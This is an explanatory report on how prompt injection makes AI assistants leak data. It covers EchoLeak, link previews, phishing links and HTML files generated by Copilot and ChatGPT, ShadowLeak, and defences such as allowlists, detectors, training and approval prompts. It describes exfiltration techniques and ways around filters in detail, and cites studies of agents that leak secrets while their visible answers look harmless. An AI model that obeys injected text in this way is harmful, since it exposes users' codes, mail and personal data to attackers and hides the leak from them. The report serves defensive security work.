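Unlike the other attacks, traffic analysis needs no injected text, so filtering the employee's email would not prevent it. An eavesdropper might learn that the accounts employee is asking about a lawsuit, but packet sizes would reveal little about a login code, because every six-digit code has the same length. Someone who could both email the employee and watch the network might try using injected text to make the assistant's answers long or short. Each answer would then carry one bit, so the login code would take 20 answers.

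## Answers that create their own link, image or file

An attacker who cannot see an assistant's answer can still receive data from it if the answer makes software contact the attacker's server. The incoming email doesn't need to contain a link, because the model writes the web address itself and the software displaying the answer turns it into a working link or image.

### How an address becomes live

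A model outputs only text, so it usually formats its answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. When the app displays an image, it requests the file from whatever address the model wrote.

That request can carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the whole address and commonly logs it. Suppose the injected text in an invoice email makes the accounts employee's assistant display a "logo" whose address ends with the latest login code. The app requests the picture from the attacker's server, and the attacker reads the code in the server's log, whether or not the picture exists.

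The channels differ in how much they need from the user once the answer has appeared.

| What the assistant produces | What contacts the attacker's server | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The app, while it displays the answer | Nothing |
| Link in a chat app with previews | The chat service, while it builds the preview | Nothing |
| Ordinary link | The user's browser | Click |
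| File containing data the assistant already had | The file, once open in a browser | Download and open it |
| File containing a fake form | The file, once the user submits the form | Download it, open it and fill it in |
| Normal answer, plus a web request in the background | The assistant's own web tool | Nothing |

Loading an image reveals some information about the user even when the image's address contains no secret. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT automatically loaded images from web pages it had summarised. Whoever hosted the images could learn the user's IP address and some browser details. This leak is far less serious than a stolen login code, but it shows that the app made requests the user had not asked for.

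### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of an image that loads by itself is EchoLeak (vulnerability number CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from published material.

The attacker sent an email that contained only text. Later the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material. Microsoft had placed three controls between that email and a leak, and the attack got past all of them:

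1. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI. The attacker phrased the email as a request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. The email also asked that the answer not mention it, so the employee would not learn that an outsider's message had played a part.
2. An output filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual Markdown notation for a link but missed a less common one that the app also accepted. At this stage the attacker could already steal data with one click.
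3. A content security policy, which is a website's list of the domains a browser may load things from, blocked images from unknown servers. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser sent the image request to Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Researchers call this a zero-click attack, although the employee still had to use Copilot.

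Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack, and their table of which defences would have stopped which step is based on reasoning, not testing. They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production system, but that claim is hard to support. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger says he reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. Bing Chat had the same problem, and Microsoft blocked image loading there in May 2023. The new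 finding from EchoLeak was that several later controls could fail in sequence.

### Link previews in chat apps

When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app often requests the page so it can show the title and a thumbnail under the link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this is the same kind of request as a click. If an assistant answers its user in such an app, a link that would otherwise leak data only when clicked leaks it as soon as the message arrives.

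The security company PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent people can message through chat apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. Turning off link previews in OpenClaw's Telegram settings stopped the leak. Willison (2024) had described the same risk in Slack, where an app can turn off previews for the messages it posts.

The remedy is therefore simple, but whoever connects the assistant to the chat app has to apply it. An employee reading the answer has no good way to tell that the preview has already sent data. The company's network logs may not show it either, since services such as Slack fetch previews with their own software.

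### Links the user clicks

An app that blocks outside images may still display links. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes tests of three places where a user can ask Copilot to summarise an email.

| Where the user asks | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Summarize" button in Outlook | Refused a crude injection. With longer, more realistic emails it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included parts of the injected text. |
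| Copilot pane beside the email in Outlook | Usually ignored the injected text or refused, but complied in some email clients. |
| Copilot in Teams | Most likely to give a normal summary followed by the attacker's addition. |

Permiso gives no counts, so the ranking is an impression and could partly reflect chance. It still matters for anyone testing Copilot, because a refusal in Outlook would have been poor evidence that Teams would refuse too. Users are also unlikely to treat the three as different products, so an employee who gets no summary from the button may ask in Teams instead.

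The researchers then made the summary end with a false security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device and a link to secure the account. This resembles the Gemini phone-number case, except that the link itself could carry data. In one test, Copilot wrote that it would search for the user's last two Teams messages with a named colleague. Permiso reports that Copilot placed recent Teams content in the attacker's link. A user who clicked the link to protect their account would have sent that content to the attacker without typing anything.

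Permiso says data theft is not guaranteed, since it depends on the user's permissions, how the app displays links, and other security products. Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Microsoft traced it partly to how certain apps rendered and handled links. Fixes were rolling out by 17 February and had reached all affected products by 11 March, 47 days after the report.

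Microsoft published the flaw the next day as CVE-2026-26133. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a severity of 7.1 and no known exploitation. The record also lists user interaction as required, which lowers the score under the standard scoring system.

### Files the assistant generates

Some assistants can also write files for the user to download. An HTML file opens as a web page, which can display a form or contact a server. In *The AI Is the Phisher*, the security company Radware describes two attacks that use such files, which it demonstrated against Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT in 2026. In both, the injected text was in a shared document or an email and contained no program code, because the assistant wrote the code.

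In the first attack, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant replied that the answer was ready and offered a link that downloaded an HTML file. The file looked like an Amazon checkout page, with fields for an email address, password, shipping address and card details. When the user submitted the form, the page sent everything to the researchers' server. As with the false phone number, the attacker could obtain information that had never been in the assistant's context.

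In the second attack, which needed no form, the assistant collected data about the user from its memory, the mailbox or connected services and encoded it in the file. Opening the file sent the data. In Radware's demonstrations, this data included a home address, a phone number, and the times when the user usually visited a café and returned home.

Radware reported the behaviour to Microsoft on 16 January 2026, and Microsoft passed the findings to the responsible product team. On 31 January, Radware reported the same kind of attack to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. Bugcrowd classified the report as "Not Applicable" on 4 February. It relayed OpenAI's view that Radware had not shown how the attack differed from other cases in which someone persuades a victim to open a malicious file. Radware replied that in its attack the user starts the conversation and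 is waiting for an answer from a system they trust, but it received no further response.

OpenAI's objection is somewhat persuasive for the fake checkout page, which would work in much the same way if a criminal had written it, but much less so for the second attack. There, the assistant looked up the user's home address and put it in the file, whereas a criminal could include the address in a ready-made HTML attachment only if they already knew it. A company's mail filter can also inspect an attachment when it arrives, but a file that the assistant writes afterwards never passes through the filter.

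In later tests, Radware could no longer reproduce either attack on either product. It infers that the companies had closed the specific paths the attacks used. This is plausible, but Radware doesn't describe a fix by either company, and an unrelated change to the models could have had the same effect. Radware also gives no success rates for the original attacks, so their reliability is unclear.

### Requests the assistant makes itself

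An attentive user might notice an attack that produces a strange link or an unexpected file. But an assistant that can open web pages may leak data without showing anything unusual, by requesting an address that contains the secret and then writing a normal summary.

Radware (2025) announced such a flaw, ShadowLeak, in September 2025. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that carries out long research tasks. An email with hidden text made the agent search the user's Gmail inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or their employer's logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*.

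In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often the visible answer reveals such a leak. They built an agent on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, placed a secret in its context and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction in its title, description, body or link text. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of those 423 runs, the final answer looked harmless. The agent never contacted that server in 120 runs with clean pages.

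The researchers then compared defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instruction to treat web content as data | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | 56.7% |
| List of allowed domains | 0% |

With the domain list in place, the agent still tried to send the secret every time, but ordinary code blocked the request. This is a best case for the list, because the attacker's domain was not on it. Two filters that searched outgoing addresses for secrets also let no secrets through, but those results are harder to interpret because the agent attempted a leak in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious addresses while the second filter was active, but do not explain how it would have known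 about the filter.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker. They put the secret in plain view, and the agent's instructions explained only how to call its tools. They argue that a more capable model might leak more often, because it follows instructions and uses tools more reliably, but they tested only one model. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate for a commercial product. The finding about the harmless answers should carry over better, because a web request and the text of an answer are separate outputs of the agent.

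How often such an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, hid instructions in white text on a web page and gave an agent access to a fictional company secret. They tried many rewordings and encodings of the instructions, once each on every model. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of cases, while GPT-5 nano and the open model gpt-oss-120b never did. Model size did not reliably predict the leak rate. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters leaked the secret in 28.3% of cases and a much smaller Qwen3 model in 8.2%, but Hermes 4, with about 405 billion parameters, did so in only 0.1%.

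These models date from 2025, but the channel still existed in 2026. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, reports that when Grok was asked to summarise a malicious web page, it opened an address containing the user's name, approximate location and prompts, without a click or warning. Adversa AI reported the leak to xAI, Grok's developer, in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

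### Blocking images and removing links

An app that blocks all external images cannot leak data by loading them, whatever the model writes. Most failures occur where the block does not apply. HuggingChat, a chat app from the AI company Hugging Face, displayed images that the model had created, which could carry data from other sources. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* disclosed the flaw after Hugging Face did not respond to a report of 1 December 2025.

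Software can also block an image too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a flaw, now fixed, in Copilot Enterprise's search function. Microsoft's software neutralised images only after the model had finished writing its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. SearchLeak was not a link-free attack, because it began with a link that the user clicked, but neutralising images too late would be just as dangerous if the instruction came from an email.

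The assistant's output may also appear in a second app. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a May 2026 case in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its own user without approval and include outside images in those emails. When the user opened one, the image request could send the attacker a link for downloading the user's files. Defenders therefore have to check everywhere the assistant's output might appear, including the user's inbox.

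Removing links has a similar weakness, because the filter has to recognise every notation that the app turns into a link. EchoLeak succeeded partly because the filter missed one. It is safer for the app to stop making links, as Amazon did with Q for Business. This is less convenient for users, and an attacker can still write out a web address for them to type or a phone number for them to call.

### Lists of allowed domains

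A list of approved domains prevents leaks only if requests to those domains cannot reach an attacker. Willison's posts and the two Copilot cases show several ways in which such requests did reach one.

| Product | Approved destination | How an outsider could get the data |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | A Teams service | The service fetched any address passed to it |
| Copilot Enterprise (SearchLeak) | Bing's image search | Bing fetched the attacker's address to analyse the picture |
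| Superhuman, an email app | Google Docs | A Google Form on the same domain stored data from the image request |
| Salesforce Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered it themselves |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own programming interface | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's account |

The Superhuman case most resembles the accounts employee's situation. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and legal messages, to the attacker's form. Superhuman has fixed the flaw. Salesforce corrected its list and also stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

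The list is still worth having because it would block an attacker who has only an ordinary server, but these failures are a reason to keep it very short. Before adding a domain, a developer needs to know whether anything on it will fetch another address, redirect a visitor or store data for a stranger. This is difficult to establish for a large domain such as Google's or Microsoft's, and the answer may change without notice.

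### Showing and checking the full address

An app can also show the complete address before the user opens a link, which helps if the domain is obviously wrong or the login code is readable at the end. This would not have shown users the stolen data in the Copilot flaw that Rehberger found in 2024, because the data was in invisible characters. A model can also encode a secret as a visible string of letters and digits, and many legitimate addresses contain such strings. OpenAI says that frequent warnings can teach people to click through without reading.

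In January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter rule for addresses that ChatGPT opens automatically. The exact address must already be in an index of public web pages, which a separate crawler builds without access to any user's conversations. An address that the model has just created to hold a login code will not be in the index, so the agent must look for another source, or the user sees a warning that the link may share information from the conversation. An approved domain name is not enough, because the rule covers the whole address.

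Anthropic applies a related rule to Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool could open only addresses that the user had supplied, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. Willison reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul found a way to leak data through links on opened pages. Paul's site had a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out personal details by choosing which links to follow. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

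A choice among permitted addresses can always carry some information. OpenAI's index still allows a small leak this way, because an attacker may own a site with many pages already in it. If 1,000 pages each stood for a different three-digit number, two requests could convey a six-digit code. The model would have to choose the correct pages, and the attacker would have to receive the requests in the right order. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make longer secrets harder to send.

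Rehberger considers the check a significant improvement, but doubts that every development team at OpenAI will apply it. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023 but left it out of the macOS and iOS apps.

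## Cleaning the input, detecting injections and training the model

Controls on links, images and files take effect only after injected text has changed the answer. Developers can also intervene earlier by removing hidden text before the model receives it, using a detector to recognise injections, or training the model to ignore them. When one of these defences succeeds, it stops the injection itself and so prevents leaks through every outbound channel the injection could have used.

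### Giving the model only what the user can see

The assistant's software can make hidden text useless to an attacker by passing the model only the words that the employee would see. Unlike a mail filter, it can remove all hidden text without judging whether any of it is malicious, because a summary loses almost nothing when it leaves out harmless text such as a newsletter's hidden preview line.

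Finding text hidden by styling requires working out how the message would look on screen. Mail apps differ in which styles they apply, so a sentence may be invisible in one app and readable in another.

Invisible characters are easier to find, because each has a fixed number in the Unicode standard. Microsoft advises defenders to remove Tag characters and other invisible characters before a mail filter or an AI assistant processes the text. If a detector runs before this cleaning, it may examine fragments of a word that the model later receives whole. Ordinary mail rarely contains Tag characters, so Microsoft regards them as a strong warning sign, and the software should record them before deleting them.

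Removing invisible characters can damage legitimate text. Deleting Tag characters turns the Welsh flag emoji into a plain flag, which hardly matters in a summary of an invoice. Some zero-width characters need more care because Persian and several Indian languages use them to control how letters join.

A third method is to render the email as a mail app would and extract the text from the image, as Microsoft's mail filter can. This handles most hiding techniques at once, including ones nobody has listed. However, it is slower, and the software may misread a digit in an invoice amount or pick up faint text that a person would overlook. The software also has to render the email without loading outside images, because requesting one could reveal to the sender that the message had been processed.

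| Text in the email | Remove hidden styling | Remove invisible characters | Read a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| White or zero-size text | Stops it, if the software recognises the styling | No effect | Stops it |
| HTML comment | Stops it, if the software also discards comments | No effect | Stops it |
| Sentence in Tag characters | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Forged message below 30 blank lines | No effect | No effect | Stops it only if the picture leaves out the lower part of the email |
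| Forged thread in plain view | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last row shows the main limit of input cleaning. Cleaning gives the model and the employee the same text, but it cannot establish whether that text is true. Even a perfect tool would have passed on Forcepoint's forged thread unchanged, because the thread was visible.

It still makes the attacker's task harder. An employee who notices a suspicious claim in the summary can open the email and find its source, and the company's mail filter can score the same words. The attacker therefore has to write text that looks plausible to both a person and a model. A strange instruction to an AI in the middle of a supplier's email could give the attack away.

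### How detectors recognise an injection

A detector is a separate program that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injection. Many detectors are small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. Such a detector gives each email a score, and the assistant's software withholds emails that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail.

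Other detectors test what the text does to a model. In a known-answer test, the software gives a model a simple task, such as repeating a code word, and adds the suspicious email. If the code word is missing from the reply, the email has probably diverted the model from that task. A forged email thread without a command would probably pass this test, because it gives the model no competing task.

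*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 existing defences, including detectors, markers and specially trained models, using four language models and two sets of simulated tasks for AI agents. Many of the defences stopped nearly all attacks that used familiar phrases about ignoring earlier instructions, but gave limited protection when the attacker presented the request as part of a routine workflow. One published detector missed a passage that described sending a company's internal messages to an outside website as a step in the company's onboarding procedure.

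He and colleagues argue that this weakness comes from judging text by its content. A detector learns from known attacks, but an attacker can word the same request in many other ways. In business email, a request for updated bank details could come from a supplier or a thief, and the text may give no sign of which.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day, of which 5 contain an injection. Its detector catches 95% of injected emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

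5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct alarms

9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95 false alarms

Each day, the detector catches about 5 injected emails and raises about 100 false alarms, so only one alarm in 22 is genuine. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes nearly nine hours a day. The detector also misses an average of one injected email every four days.

Catching more injections would barely change this ratio. A detector that caught all 5 would still produce 100 false alarms. To make half the alarms genuine, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%, or one harmless email in 2,100.

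The same detector looks much better in a test with many attacks. If 500 of the 10,000 emails contained injections, it would produce 475 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. To predict how a detector will perform, a company therefore needs to know the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary business mail, which a score from a balanced test set doesn't give.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the software responds to it. Deleting 100 genuine emails a day would be unacceptable in an accounts department. If the assistant instead leaves those emails in the inbox without summarising them, 100 employees each have to read one message themselves. That is a minor inconvenience, and no analyst has to review the alarms.

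A company could also raise an alarm only when two detectors both flag an input. If both had the rates above and made their errors independently, they would catch about 4.5 of the 5 injections and raise only one false alarm a day. Real detectors' errors are unlikely to be that independent. A security newsletter that quotes an injection could mislead both, and a well-disguised attack could get past both.

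### Marking untrusted text

Markers leave the text in place and show the model where it came from. The software puts a label before and after the email, and the developer instructs the model to treat anything between the labels as material to work on, not as a command. Some systems instead put a special character between all the words of the untrusted text, so that the reminder continues throughout a long document.

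An attacker may try to forge the closing label so that the rest of the email appears to come from the developer. Developers can make this harder by choosing a new random label for each request or by deleting anything in the email that resembles a label. Labels alone had no effect on the small model that Lan and colleagues tested, although larger models may follow them more often.

Even a model that follows the labels perfectly would repeat the false amount in a forged thread, because its task is to summarise the email. Instructing the model to attribute claims to the sender, as in "the sender says the amount has changed", would be more useful here, because the employee would at least know whose claim it was.

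### Training models to ignore instructions in content

Training is meant to make the model respect the labels more reliably. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) examines two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Both reserve tokens to separate the user's instructions from outside content, and remove those tokens from incoming text so that an attacker cannot forge them.

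StruQ trains a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. The training data combines ordinary requests with examples in which the outside content contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains a model that already follows instructions. Each example pairs an answer to the user's request with one that obeys the injected text, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

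Both methods reduced the success of known handwritten attacks to nearly zero. Automated attacks, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the injected text to improve its effect, still succeeded against StruQ about 60% of the time. SecAlign stopped almost all of them, so it seemed a much stronger defence until Pandya and colleagues designed a new attack against it.

A model trained this way can still mislead its user because the training examples teach it to ignore competing instructions, and a false date or amount in an email is not an instruction. For an assistant that only writes summaries, training should help most against commands such as "add this warning" or "do not mention this notice", but it gives the model no way to tell which of two invoice amounts is correct.

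### Results in recent system cards

The major developers now train their commercial models to resist injection, and some publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026, gives results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with several model developers, a US government centre and the UK AI Security Institute.

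The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and chose ones that had worked on several models. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as sending out private data, deleting files or making a payment. For Fable 5.1, the success rate was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15.

After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. An email assistant with tools is probably most like the last group. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

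The test conditions make Fable 5.1's score harder to interpret. Anthropic's general blocking classifiers passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This seems to have made little difference, because attacks succeeded in about 0.06% of those runs and 0.07% of the runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Anthropic also left out the extra defences against injection that it adds to its products, so a finished product may do better than this score.

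Those extra defences include a check on incoming content. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also has a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both. An assistant that answers only in text takes no actions for the classifier to block, so it depends on the content check and the model's training.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated attacker called GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts when it typed its attack as the user. Indirect attacks, in which the malicious text was in an email, web page, file or other content that an agent processed, had an average success rate of 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The two smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower indirect rates of 3.32%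 and 2.94%.

Google has published less detail. According to VentureBeat, the model card for Gemini 3 describes increased resistance to prompt injection and improvements over earlier models but gives no absolute attack success rates. Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on where the agent worked, so a single average is of little use for judging a particular product.

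Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to injection than Opus 4.7, although added safeguards made up the difference in practice. A company that switches its assistant to a new model should therefore repeat its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since these results. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection.

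These results give little information about false answers. Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions, so a summary with the wrong invoice amount or a criminal's phone number would not count as a successful attack. OpenAI's averages combine several test environments and give no separate rate for email summaries. The study by He and colleagues explicitly excludes attacks that only change the text of an answer.

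A company can fill part of this gap with a simple test. It could send its assistant invented supplier emails, some containing a forged message with a different amount, and count the summaries that repeat the false amount without attributing it to the sender. The test should include attacks without hidden text or commands, because training and input cleaning are least likely to stop those.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

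Most tests use a fixed set of attacks, which favours defences built with similar attacks in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps revising the injected text until an attack succeeds.

Published defences have done much worse under these conditions. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated attacker had full knowledge of each defence and could observe the agent's responses. Defences that had performed well against fixed attacks failed between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time. Pandya and colleagues' attack succeeded against SecAlign 75% of the time on one model and 57% on another, although handwritten attacks had almost never worked against it.

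Pandya and colleagues assumed an attacker who could inspect the model's internal calculations and knew everything else in its context. A criminal who emails an accounts department has neither advantage if the assistant uses a closed commercial model. The study refutes the claim that such training makes a model secure, but because of these assumptions its percentages don't predict how often a real email would succeed.

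AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own defence, held up better. When an agent proposes an action, AttriGuard repeats that step after weakening anything in the outside content that might work as a command. If the agent no longer proposes the action, AttriGuard blocks it. If the employee asks an agent to forward an invoice to a manager, for example, the agent should still propose this when the step is repeated, because the request came from the employee. It should no longer propose sending the login code to a stranger.

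AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent running on Gemini 2.5. The defence roughly doubled the text the models had to process and slightly reduced their success at ordinary tasks. He et al. designed both the defence and the adaptive test, so an independent attacker might find a weakness they missed. AttriGuard checks only actions, so it would not stop a false warning in a summary.

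The same caution applies to the system-card results. Participants in Gray Swan's competitions often tailor their attacks to particular models, and those models then do worse on the benchmark. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 therefore measures its resistance to attacks written for other models.

Results also change as attackers find new methods. When Claude Opus 5 came out, attackers had a 2.0% success rate against it after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for Opus 5 is 4.8%. The newer attacks most likely explain the increase.

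### Why a low success rate is not a guarantee

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker has a better than even chance after 69 attempts. Reducing the rate to 0.1% helps a great deal, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

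| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for an older model on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives measured rates for three newer models. In each case, the formula predicts a somewhat higher rate than the tests found.

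| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts, measured | Ten attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The difference grows with more attempts. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, if attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100.

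Most users would then face little risk, but anyone whose assistant resembled the weak scenario would be at high risk. Success could also vary with the wording of an email. An average rate of 1% could mean that every email has a small chance of success, or that one email in 100 nearly always works. In the second case, a criminal who finds that email can send it to thousands of companies that use the same assistant. Anthropic warns of this in its card, noting that the attacker doesn't need to target a specific user.

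An attacker can open an account with the same assistant that a company uses, send test emails to their own mailbox and change the wording until the summary comes out as they want. Even if this takes 100 attempts, the company's accounts department would receive only the final email, and the company's logs would contain none of the failures. The assistant's maker may notice the trials, and company-specific settings may still defeat the final version.

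## Limiting what the assistant can read and send

An attacker who has refined an email in this way may need only one attempt against the accounts department. Developers can prepare by assuming that injected text will sometimes control the model, and by limiting what the model can read and where it can send information. Ordinary code and product settings enforce these limits, so they hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

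### What the assistant can read

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises one email needs the text of that email, but not the rest of the mailbox, the company's shared files or a memory of earlier conversations. Many assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, have much wider access because their access depends on the user's permissions rather than the task.

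Suppose the accounts employee's mailbox contains the login code and the supplier's bank details, and a shared folder contains the payroll. The table shows which of these secrets an attacker could get the assistant to reveal by injecting text.

| What the assistant can read | Login code | Bank details | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open email | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| The open email and its thread | Out of reach | Exposed if the thread contains them | Out of reach |
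| The mailbox, except automated security messages | Out of reach | Exposed | Out of reach |
| The whole mailbox | Exposed | Exposed | Out of reach |
| The whole mailbox and shared files | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The third setting works only if the software recognises every message that contains a code, and it could miss a message from an unfamiliar service. The narrower settings also require a fresh conversation, because an earlier answer that quoted the code would put it back in the context.

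Narrow access makes the assistant less useful. If it can read only the open email, it cannot tell the employee how much the company owes a supplier. Developers could avoid much of this problem by setting access separately for each function. The "Summarise" button would give the model one email, and a separate search function would read the whole mailbox.

These settings limit only what the assistant can reveal, not what the employee can read out over the phone.

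### Whom the assistant can write to

Developers can also limit what the assistant sends. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector that lets an AI assistant use a Proton mailbox. Its read-only setting provides no tools that can change mail or files. A middle setting lets the assistant file, label and draft messages but leaves out the five tools that send them. The full setting includes all the tools.

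The connector removes these tools instead of telling the model not to use them. According to Considus, an attacker can use injected text to talk the model out of a refusal, but cannot make it use a tool it does not have.

In the full setting, the connector also restricts recipients by recording where each email address appeared. The assistant may write to an address that has appeared in a header, such as the From or Cc line, but not to one found only in the body of a message or in an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a configuration file that the assistant cannot access. This rule would probably have blocked the forwarding instruction that Sublime Security found in October 2026, unless the address in the hidden text had also appeared in a header.

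However, the rule allows a reply to the attacker, whose address is in the From line of the malicious email. A fixed list of colleagues and established suppliers would block that reply, but it would also prevent the assistant from writing to new customers. The list would still allow messages to a supplier whose mailbox a criminal had taken over.

Alternatively, the assistant can save a draft for the employee to send. This stops automatic replies, but the employee may overlook confidential details in the draft and cannot see invisible characters.

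The connector can save drafts without asking. To send a message, the assistant must set a "confirmed" flag, which it should do only after showing the user the recipient, subject and text. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because an assistant under an attacker's control could set the flag without showing the user anything. A confirmation button outside the model's control would not have this weakness, but it would still depend on the user paying attention.

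### How carefully people review approvals

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from coding agents, which ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

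A test of dangerous commands is more informative. According to the developer blog Hyrax, human testers for Anthropic caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it used the findings to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default on several plans.

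Poorly designed approval prompts may explain some of the early misses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports fall into both groups.

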